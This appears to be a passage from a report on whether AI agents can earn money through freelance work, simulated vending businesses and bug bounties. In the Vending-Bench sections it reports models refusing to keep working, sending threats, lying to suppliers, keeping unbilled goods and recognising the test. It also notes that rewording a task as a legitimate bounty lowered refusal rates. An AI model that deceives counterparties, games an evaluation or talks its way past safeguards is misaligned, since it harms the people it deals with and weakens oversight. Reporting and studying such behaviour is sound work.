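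Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores on all three tests would not mean that AI could replace people in these professions. They expected people to spend less time producing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, as programmers already do. That seems right for an ordinary job, and Epoch's later tests support it. A freelance project is closer to a task that agents can do alone, because the client has already separated it from the rest of the business. Brand and Burnham also say that the RLI's tidy files are more realistic for freelancing than for office work. The RLI is therefore the better guide to the narrower question of whether an agent can do work that it could sell.

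But all three tests give the agent one set of instructions and accept one set of results, so, like the coding tests, they leave out exchanges with a client. Those exchanges could cause an agent to fail, but they could also help it. For example, a client could point out that a video is too short and let the agent fix it, which the RLI does not allow.

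## Scaffolds: what turns a model into a worker

Some of that feedback can come from another agent. When the Center for AI Safety tested new models on the RLI in July 2026, it had a second agent open each deliverable, compare it with the brief and send it back if something was wrong. It also gave the models better tools and bigger budgets. These are all parts of the scaffold, which can change how much an agent gets done even if the model stays the same.

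### From brief to deliverable

The tree-care advertisement from the RLI, a short animation set to the client's voice recording, is a convenient example of what a scaffold does. An agent might do the job like this:

1. It reads the brief. The scaffold puts the client's instructions into the model's input, along with a list of the files and a description of each tool.
2. It plans. The model writes out the steps, such as finding where each sentence starts in the recording, drawing the scenes and animating them.
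3. It calls a tool, perhaps a command that measures the length of the recording.
4. It reads the result and chooses its next action. This can go on for hundreds of rounds.
5. It stores notes. The model saves the timings and the brand colours in a file, so that it can look them up when it draws the last scene.
6. It checks. The agent plays back parts of the video and compares them with the brief.
7. It hands in the finished file and stops.

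Checking its work lets the agent fix faults before the client, who might refuse to pay, finds them. Xu and colleagues also list error recovery as a function of the scaffold. When a program crashes or a command fails, the model can try something else only if the scaffold gives it a record of what happened.

### Tools, notes and sub-agents

Agents mostly control a computer in one of two ways. With command-line tools, the model writes an instruction as text and gets text back. This is quick and exact, and a single command can resize 200 photographs. Other programs rely on windows, menus and buttons, so the agent needs "computer use". The scaffold takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the scaffold carries out the action and takes another screenshot. Computer use is slow, and the model can misread the screen or click in the wrong place, but it lets the agent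 check its work visually. An agent that can't look at a 3D model from several sides is unlikely to notice that the back is missing.

A model also has a limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a job outgrows the window, the scaffold has to drop or shorten the older material, and anything the agent still needs must be stored elsewhere. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending-machine business while seeing only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history. The agents could save information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database they could search by meaning.

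Notes help an agent remember only if it reads them again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that test, wrote a long summary of each day's sales and stock but never retrieved any of them. A person who tried the same task used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Backlund and Petersson suggest that Sonnet's summaries may still have been useful, because writing things out can help a model reason.

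Sub-agents also save space, because each has its own context window and gives the main agent only a short report. But the main agent may know only what is in that report. In Vending-Bench, a sub-agent stocked the vending machine, collected the cash and set the prices. Most models gave it instructions and didn't follow up, while Sonnet often asked it what it had done.

### The setup for the Remote Labor Index

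The Center for AI Safety built its July 2026 setup from products that any operator could use. Claude models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's models ran in Codex CLI, each the developer's own coding agent. The Center's main change was to add a computer-use tool.

Each agent worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work, GIMP for images, Kdenlive for video, MuseScore for sheet music and LibreOffice for documents. It had up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The center chose limits that agents would not hit on too many projects. The $150 budget is three-quarters of what the median client paid for the work.

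The center found that adding a "worker-critic loop" was especially useful. The worker agent produces a deliverable, and a separate critic agent reviews it as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and checking everything against the brief. The worker then revises it until the critic approves it or the money runs out.

According to the center, this helps because workers are too optimistic about their own output and rarely examine it critically. A critic that opened the eight-second video from the RLI's launch would have detected that it was too short. It probably also helps that the critic starts without a long history of decisions that seemed sensible at the time. The loop also lets an agent make good use of a larger budget, which it might otherwise leave unspent after a poor first attempt.

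The center doesn't report how much the loop added to the scores. Even with this loop, GPT-5.5 handed in its faked picture of a bathroom, either because the critic missed the problem or because the budget ran out before the worker had fixed it. To spot the fake, the critic would have had to open the 3D file and look around, and the center considers this kind of computer use one of the things agents are still worst at.

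### How much is due to the scaffold

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 10 of the 240 RLI projects in a scaffold called Claude Cowork. In July, Fable 5 completed 38 in the new setup. The Center for AI Safety reports no run of Opus 4.6 in the new setup or of Fable 5 in the old one, so strictly speaking, none of the 28 extra projects can be credited to the model alone.

The gain can still be roughly split, because Opus 4.8 ran in the same scaffold as Fable 5 and completed 20 projects. Fable 5 completed 18 more, probably mostly because it is the better model, although it also had three times the budget. The other 10 projects, or 36% of the gain, came when the model and the scaffold changed together, so either could be responsible. This split assumes that the two effects add together, but a stronger model may benefit more from a critic because it is better at acting on the criticism.

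A cleaner way to measure a scaffold's effect is to change the scaffold while keeping the same model. Backlund and Petersson did this by running GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history. The agents with more history did worse. They used their note-taking tools about as much as the others, so the extra history didn't replace notes. The result comes from only five runs per setting of a small model that is now very old, and runs of the same model varied a lot. It is a reason to test a bigger memory before paying for it, but it is weak evidence of how today's models would respond.

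Others have kept the scaffold and changed the model. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that Claude Code had been available for nine months before it became reliable enough for daily programming, and credits Claude Opus 4.5 with the improvement. This is one developer's experience, and Anthropic presumably also improved Claude Code over those months.

A new model doesn't improve everything, though. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports a test by the security company Endor Labs. Replacing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 cut the cost by 72% and the median time per task from 7.2 minutes to 1.9, but the share of secure solutions stayed about the same. Endor Labs also threw out 63 solutions because the model had memorized the published fix in training.

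Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Vending-Bench, shows the largest differences between models in a shared setup. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 finishes a simulated year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. On this evidence, a scaffold strongly affects what an agent can attempt, since no model can inspect a 3D file without a tool to open it. But the choice of model seems to matter more once the tools are adequate.

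### How long runs go wrong

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, designed Vending-Bench to test whether an agent could keep doing a simple job for a long time. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. It searches for wholesalers, orders goods by email, has a sub-agent stock the machine, and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies.

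The simulation uses a formula to calculate what customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a normal level of sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales change when the price does. Suppose the machine normally sells ten cans of cola a day at $2, and cola has an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, or 20% more, sales fall by 30%, to seven cans. The simulation then adjusts this figure for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, and adds random noise.

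None of this is difficult. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,218, counting cash and unsold stock, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But two of Sonnet's runs made no profit, and in the worst it sold nothing.

The failures often began with a delivery. A wholesaler's email would give an expected date, and on that morning the agent would tell the sub-agent to stock the machine. The goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported that they weren't there. A person would have looked again in the afternoon. Several models instead treated the business as being in serious trouble:

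- In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime, and then refused to do any more work.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived. The deadline shrank from 30 days to one second.
- OpenAI's o3-mini went off to look for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it began writing that it would use a tool instead of calling the tool, and it did this for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

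Misreading the situation is a likelier cause of the agents' failures than full memory. An agent's own alarmed messages became part of the input for its next decision, which could lead it to keep building on the mistake. The failures didn't consistently follow the point when memory filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after that point, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17.

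Long runs also give rare mistakes more chances to happen. According to a chart from AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, a typical run takes about 75 turns on coding tests such as SWE-Bench Pro and about 2,000 on Vending-Bench 2. If an agent had a 1-in-2,000 chance on each turn of making a mistake it never recovered from, it would get through 75 turns 96% of the time, but through 2,000 turns only 37% of the time. An agent doing paid work has to handle one job after another from the same accounts, so the longer run is the better comparison. A scaffold can reduce the risk by starting each job with a clean context, but the agent then depends on its notes for everything it needs to know about earlier clients.

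### A harder simulation and better models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, which takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they promised, or go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders than it had in the first version. A reminder to check the storeroom again the next day might have prevented some of that version's failures.

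The latest balances, from mid-November, appear in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The table combines them with September figures from Andon Labs for selected models.

| Model | Average balance after one simulated year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
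| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's average a margin of $1,074 either way, so Gemini's lead of about $970 may be due to chance. The best models no longer stop working properly partway through the year. They keep using their tools at a steady rate and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short guide to the benchmark, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the best balance so far.

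Fable 5.2 leads the RLI scores that Anthropic published in November but comes only 12th here. According to 新智元, it recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity and a reference price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and its weak bargaining left it paying 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the low score. Still, the model might behave differently with a real shop, so its balance is a poor guide to how it would do there.

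A final balance also doesn't show how the agent made the money. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out that end results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and it also measures performance at individual sites and over time. In the September runs, Andon Labs found all three new models lying to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had billed it for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. Real suppliers talk to one another, and real customers can ask their bank to reverse a payment, so agents might lose some of these profits outside the simulation.

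The simulation also spares the agent several of the hardest jobs. A fictional company provides the machine, the location and the bank account. The balance excludes the bill for running the model, which was $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Most importantly, the formula guarantees customers for popular, reasonably priced products. In Andon Labs' real-money trial, where agents had to find their own customers, several of the businesses made no sales.

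## Finding security flaws for bounties

Earning bug bounties takes much less selling than freelancing or running an online shop, and anyone can submit a report. The work is remote, and a hunter can prove a flaw exists by triggering it, so acceptance depends less on the buyer's taste than it does for a logo. Bounties therefore looked like a natural first income for an agent, and in 2025 an AI system called XBOW reached the top of the rankings on HackerOne, one of the largest bounty platforms. Since then, models have become far better at finding flaws, but several programmes have cut, paused or ended their payments.

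### How a bounty pays

Lunary, a platform for AI developers, once had a fault that let any user delete another organisation's projects, because the code never checked who owned them. A hunter reported it through a bounty site. The report gave a title, the faulty lines of code and the steps for reproducing the problem with two test accounts. Such a report usually goes through these stages:

1. The organisation publishes a scope, which lists the systems people may test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the methods it forbids.
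2. The hunter finds a flaw within that scope and submits a report.
3. Staff or volunteers triage the report, meaning that they reproduce the problem and decide whether it is a security flaw, an ordinary bug or nothing at all.
4. They check whether someone else has already reported it. Usually only the first reporter gets paid.
5. They rate the severity as low, medium, high or critical, which largely sets the price.
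6. The organisation or platform pays a person or company whose identity it has verified.

Triage takes skilled people a lot of time. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the process at curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on. Seven experienced maintainers shared the work. Assessing one report took anywhere from hours to several days, and they dismissed most reports. Elsewhere, the exchange with the hunter can last weeks or months, so an agent that needs the payment for next week's computing might run out of money before the bounty arrives.

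### A benchmark priced in bounties

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on rebuilt versions of 25 real software systems. These contained 40 security flaws for which organisations had already paid people rewards of $10 to $30,485 each.

In the hardest tasks, the agent got the code, a running copy of the system and any logins it needed, but no hint about what was wrong. It had to write a program that triggered a flaw. The researchers' software then ran that program against the original system and repaired versions. If the program worked on the original but failed on at least one repaired version, the agent had found the flaw that the repair fixed.

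The best of eight agents, OpenAI's o3 in the company's own coding scaffold, found five of the 40 flaws, with up to three attempts at each. The bounties for those five came to $3,720 and the tokens cost an estimated $123, so each dollar spent on tokens earned about $30. Memorised reports probably explain little of this, because about four-fifths of the reward money across all eight agents was for flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

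Still, $3,720 is the price of the flaws, not what the agent would have earned. Each system contained at least one flaw that somebody had judged worth paying for, while a real hunter can spend weeks on a system and find nothing. Nobody in the test had to read reports or rule out duplicates either. The totals also leave out the harm criminals could do with the flaws, which Zhang and colleagues consider harder to quantify.

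The agents were much better at fixing flaws that had been described to them than at finding flaws themselves. The same o3 agent fixed 90% of the described flaws, worth $14,152 in rewards. All these models are now obsolete, but the difference between finding and fixing has become more important as the market has changed.

### XBOW's rise on HackerOne

XBOW is a start-up whose product, also called XBOW, tests websites for flaws. It took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025 and worldwide by August. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports.

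| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Accepted but not resolved ("triaged") | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative, but needing no action | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Organisations accepted 433 of the 886 reports that had a decision, or about half. XBOW writes that programme owners confirmed every submission, but these figures contradict that. The 303 triaged reports went mostly to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing, so the number that earned money was probably well below 433.

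The company describes the system as needing no human input. That is a fair description of the search itself, but people worked on both sides of it. Staff helped to interpret the programmes' rules, and they still got some wrong: one programme that didn't allow automatic scanners expelled XBOW. They built a scoring system to pick promising targets. They also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers adjusted the system, as its founder, Oege de Moor, explained in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*

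XBOW's engineers also used ordinary, non-AI checks to verify each finding instead of trusting the language model's report. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credited the system's success to these checks, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Depending on the kind of flaw, up to 10% of findings were still false alarms, which is presumably one reason the human review was useful.

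Even so, de Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had earned less from bounties than it cost to run, although many payments were still outstanding. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins said that most of the flaws XBOW found were of low to medium severity, which earn smaller rewards. HackerOne later separated companies from individuals on its leaderboards because XBOW had a staff and venture funding.

After reaching first place worldwide, the company stopped competing for leaderboard rank. Waisman (2025) explains in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company would focus on customers who want to test their software before release. Bounties had publicly tested and advertised a product that the company could sell in other ways. An agent with nothing else to sell would have had to rely on bounties for its income.

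### What models found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because criminals might misuse it. The partners used it to search their own software for security flaws, and Anthropic used it to search more than 1,000 open-source projects.

By late May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws of their own, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

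Anthropic has since used an unreleased model to find critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems (Anthropic, *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, 2026). There is now little doubt that the best models can find flaws that organisations would want to know about.

The number of findings that a bounty programme would pay for is much harder to estimate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total had reached 37,966 by early November and that the share Anthropic counts as true positives had risen to 94.2%. But that share includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers decline to fix. A bounty hunter would earn nothing for a duplicate and often nothing for a flaw that the organisation doesn't think is worth fixing.

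AI models can also rate flaws as more severe than the software's maintainers do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The organisation's rating sets the reward, so a hunter who budgeted from the model's ratings would often earn less than expected.

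VulnCheck, a security company, also criticises how few of the findings have been fixed, counting only 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked this criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found the criticism partly sound and partly a misreading. VulnCheck's count does seem too low. In September, Garrity found 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger but 421 on its dashboard, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 at the end of November. None of these counts includes partners' repairs to their own products. Even the highest count is small compared with the number of findings, mainly because people have to check each one, report it and arrange a repair.

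The search itself can be cheap. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs turned up one critical flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the critical flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means about 50, each finding cost roughly $400, not counting the work of sorting the valuable ones from the rest.

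Proving how serious a flaw is can cost more. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic spent just under $2,000 demonstrating what an attacker could do with an already known Linux flaw.

### Findings that earn nothing

In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 reports of vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), 41 identified a real problem, but the maintainers classed 36 of these as ordinary bugs and only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Three others described things that weren't bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

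So 91% of the reports were about real problems, but only 11% were about vulnerabilities. This is partly because curl raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw. Models also tend to try combinations of settings that no user is likely to choose. Stenberg says that users had never run into the problems in these reports, and that some were unlikely to cause trouble.

curl no longer pays for reports, but prices from elsewhere give an idea of what these would be worth. GitHub, the largest host of software projects, now pays most outside researchers $250 for a low-severity flaw in its own systems. At that rate, the five confirmed flaws would earn $1,250. If all 45 reports had cost $400 each to produce, the bill would be $18,000. This combines figures from three different organisations, and curl is probably harder than most targets because so many people have already searched it.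 On the other hand, one critical flaw at GitHub's public rate of $10,000 would pay for 25 findings. A bounty hunter's income can depend heavily on a few serious finds, which makes it hard for an agent to plan on covering its bills each month.

An important finding may also have no buyer. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

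The discovery may have saved many organisations from adopting a weak standard, but no one had posted a reward for it. The work cost $100,000, which is as much as GitHub's public programme would pay for ten critical flaws. Anthropic could treat that cost as research, but an agent that had to support itself would have lost all the money.

### How the bounty programmes responded

curl's experience shows how quickly the market changed. Throughout 2025 and into early 2026, its maintainers received so many worthless AI-written reports that they ended the bounty on 1 February. When curl returned to HackerOne in March, without rewards, the reports were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about the same as in 2024, while the number of reports had doubled from the 2025 rate.

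Ending the payments may have driven away people who were submitting anything a chatbot produced. Better models probably helped too, since developers of many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

Good reports have burdened curl's maintainers more than bad ones did. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day (Willison, 2026). The maintainers accepted no reports in July, a break Stenberg (2026) had announced two weeks earlier in *curl summer of bliss*. For a stretch in October, about ten new reports arrived each day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 24 October). Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls the change part of a survival strategy and expects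 no relief for several months.

Stenberg also objects to calling the reports "slop". In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that all of the hundreds received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

On 1 October, by contrast, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Money may partly explain the difference from curl. Someone with a cheap agent loses little by sending 100 doubtful reports to a programme that might pay thousands of dollars for one of them, but has less reason to send them to a project that never pays.

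Other programmes closed for lack of money or capacity. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source software, stopped taking new submissions in the spring. Node.js, a widely used software toolkit, announced a similar pause in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

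GitHub kept paying bounties but changed who gets the most. Since 27 July it has run two programmes, one open to everyone and one by invitation only.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Before GitHub moved its top rewards to a VIP tier, any researcher could earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers can now qualify for the higher rates with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers get up to four submissions to build a record (GitHub, 2026).

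This limit removes an agent's main advantage, its ability to search and report on a huge scale. If each report had the 11% chance of acceptance that Anthropic's scanner achieved at curl, an agent sending four reports would have about a 38% chance of getting at least one accepted. At XBOW's rate of about one in two, the chance would be about 94%. Careful checking before submission therefore helps more than sending more reports, but an agent can't easily tell in advance which of the real bugs it finds a maintainer will consider security flaws.

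A capable agent with an established account can still find bounty programmes that pay. Google paid a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The company has raised rewards for Android and lowered some for Chrome, and it now prefers short reports with a working demonstration. In Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, warns against dismissing AI-generated reports outright.

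An agent that hunts for bounties will face more competition. Many hunters now use similar models, so they are more likely to find the same flaws, in which case all but the first to report get nothing. Software companies can run the models on their own code before outsiders see it, and Anthropic scans open-source projects for free. The supply of reported flaws has also grown enormously, while the number of people able to check them has hardly changed.

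Agents may eventually earn more from fixing flaws than from finding them. HackerOne says that flaws are now found faster than they can be fixed, and Google has directed bounty hunters affected by its pause to a programme that rewards patches. The agents tested in BountyBench were also far better at fixing flaws than at finding them. But maintainers have to review fixes too. Some of the patches that Anthropic's scanner proposed to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

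### Who can use the strongest models

Mythos Preview, the model behind most of these finds, was never available to ordinary bounty hunters. In November 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is generally available but has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

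Anthropic had already set up a Cyber Verification Program that let security professionals use its models for legitimate work without some of the safeguards. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged this program with Project Glasswing in October, creating three levels of access.

Safeguards can block honest work. They stopped Fable 5 from completing a simple repair task that was worded like a security report. In the earlier BountyBench tests, o3 refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time in OpenAI's scaffold, but only 0.37% of the time in the researchers' own scaffold, whose instructions described the work as a legitimate bug bounty. Telling a model that the work is legitimate may be less effective now that Anthropic checks who the customer is.

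An agent can't pass such a check by being good at finding flaws, because its operator has to apply. The operators most likely to qualify are established security firms, which can sell their services directly to clients, as XBOW chose to do.

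## Platform access: accounts, identity and payment

Freelance marketplaces also check who is behind an account. The large ones require a person to give a legal name, show their face on request and take responsibility for whatever the account does. An agent's operator has to pass these checks, though the agent can do much of the work afterwards. Upwork also wants the operator to approve bids and sign contracts.

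### From sign-up to payout

Freelancer.com's *User Agreement* (2025) excludes anyone who can't form a legally binding contract. This rules out software, so an agent that designs charts can't sell them to clients there as a user in its own right. A free account belongs to an individual, who is responsible "for all actions taken by the account, without limitation". Adding a business name doesn't change this, and a company can be the user only if it pays for a corporate account. Freelancer.com leaves users to enforce their own contracts, so a client whose charts never arrive needs a person or company to pursue.

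Agents also face bot detection. In 2025 Upwork added more CAPTCHA checks at sign-in and at other sensitive steps, such as password resets, to stop automated attacks. Its current rules, *Use bots and other automation properly*, define a bot as any script, browser extension or outside service that automatically sends requests, collects data or acts faster than a person could. Even a tool that refreshes a page on a timer can get an account restricted. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent block, and Upwork makes no exceptions for productivity tools.

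A freelancer who wants to automate something on Upwork can apply for an API key, a credential that lets software use the site through an approved channel. Upwork reviews both the account and the intended use. It still forbids key holders from sending proposals in bulk or copying data from the site.

An agent can't honestly pass the next step, the identity check, without a person. Upwork may ask for a government photo ID, a code sent to a phone, and a short video call or photo to confirm that the person on the ID matches the profile picture. Users have seven days to respond, and until they do, they can't submit proposals, accept direct offers or withdraw earnings. Upwork says the checks are mainly meant to prevent fraud and comply with "know your customer" rules, which require financial firms to establish who their customers are. It repeats the checks from time to time, so the operator has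 to remain available.

Freelancer.com can ask users for a video interview about their identity, background and skills. An operator who sells charts made by an agent could struggle to answer questions about chart-making if they have never made one themselves.

Newer models may do better than the ones that failed AISI's simulated identity check, but an agent with no person behind it would have to deceive the marketplace to pass. Upwork warns that deliberately uploading false documents is a crime and leads to permanent suspension. Fiverr's *Our Community Standards* prohibits using AI-generated pictures or video to misrepresent yourself when creating or verifying an account.

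An account also needs a profile and, before long, some reviews. Fiverr allows each person one account and bans invented names, photos and biographies. It also forbids people from using their own details to open a profile for someone else. That rule seems aimed at borrowed accounts, but an operator who opened a profile and left an agent to run it would come close to breaking it.

Reviews let clients judge a stranger, so Fiverr bans buying or trading them. Freelancer.com owns the reviews on its site, and sellers can't use them on other sites or transfer an account without permission. An agent that loses its account therefore loses its track record.

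Finally, somebody has to receive the money and declare it. On Upwork, the name on the ID must match the name on the tax information and the withdrawal method. Freelancer.com makes payouts such as wire transfers only to a beneficiary who matches the user's identity documents. Tax authorities use tax forms to identify who earned the income, and matching names make it harder to launder money or collect somebody else's earnings. Freelancer.com also requires sellers to keep a minimum balance before they bid, as security for its fees, so the chart agent's operator would have to deposit a little money before the agent could bid there.

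### What the rules say about AI-made work

Marketplaces accept AI that helps a freelancer more readily than AI that replaces one. Fiverr allows AI in every service category as a support for the freelancer's skill and effort, "not as a replacement for them". Freelancers don't have to list every tool they use, but they must respect a client's request for work made without AI. Fiverr's *Community Standards* also require customised work for each order, so a seller can't deliver the same AI-generated picture to 100 clients.

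If a client complains about AI use, Fiverr considers whether the work is accurate, suits the client's needs and reflects the freelancer's "own professional effort and meaningful input". A freelancer who is deceptive about how the work was done can lose the payment and the account. The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, evaluates only the deliverable. An agent could match a professional's work and still break Fiverr's rules if its operator had contributed nothing.

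Upwork doesn't ban generative AI. According to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025), Upwork's September 2025 terms forbid workers from passing off AI-generated content as their own original work, particularly when the contract prohibits AI.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small tasks such as labelling pictures, is much stricter. Workers may use scripts to search for tasks but not to complete them, because work done by a bot is "not human intelligence", according to the site's *Acceptable Use Policy*. Buyers are paying for a person's judgement, which software doesn't provide even when its answer is correct. Workers who use bots can lose their accounts and any unpaid rewards. *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity* describes a tax interview and an individual review of identity documents for each US worker. The site stopped accepting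 new customers on 30 July 2026, so newcomers can no longer join.

In August 2026, Upwork launched an official connection for AI agents based on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI tools use outside services. Upwork (2026) had noticed agents trying to log in on their users' behalf to look for people to hire. Freelancers' agents can also use the connection to search for jobs, draft proposals and submit finished work. Every connection requires an authenticated Upwork account.

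*Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarises the rules of the trial that preceded the launch. Those rules sort an agent's actions by how much a person has to do.

| Action | Examples | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search for jobs, view profiles | Nothing |
| Draft and confirm | Submit a proposal, send a message, post a job | Confirm before it goes out |
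| Binding | Sign a contract, move money | Log in to Upwork and authenticate |

Under Upwork's trial terms, the user is responsible for everything the agent does, and any message or proposal it drafts for another user to see must be labeled as drafted by the agent. Upwork restructured these terms in July, so details may have changed by the launch, but a customer quoted in the launch announcement still describes the agent previewing every change and waiting for confirmation.

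Upwork's rules require a person to approve an agent's bids and contracts, so an agent that follows them can't earn autonomously there, even if it does all the work. Each approval might take only seconds, but the time adds up on small, low-paying jobs, which are the ones coding agents do most reliably. If one proposal in 30 wins a job and the operator spends a minute on each proposal, every job won takes half an hour of a person's time. That is reasonable for a $200 project but far too much for a $5 one.

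### Who signs and who gets paid

Current law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so an agent can't be a party to a contract or hold a bank account. Software can still make contracts on people's behalf. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract between the parties who use them, even if nobody has read the terms. If the chart agent sells through its own website and promises a client 50 charts by Friday, its operator will probably be legally bound to deliver them.

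An operator can put a company between themselves and the agent, so that the company makes the contracts and holds the bank account. But someone still has to register the company, and the bank will ask who owns and controls it.

An operator can also give an agent a payment card or a separate account with a spending limit. This is probably the simplest way to let an agent buy things, and the limit caps the loss from a mistake. The operator is still the bank's customer, has passed the identity check, and owes whatever the agent spends.

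### Payment without a bank

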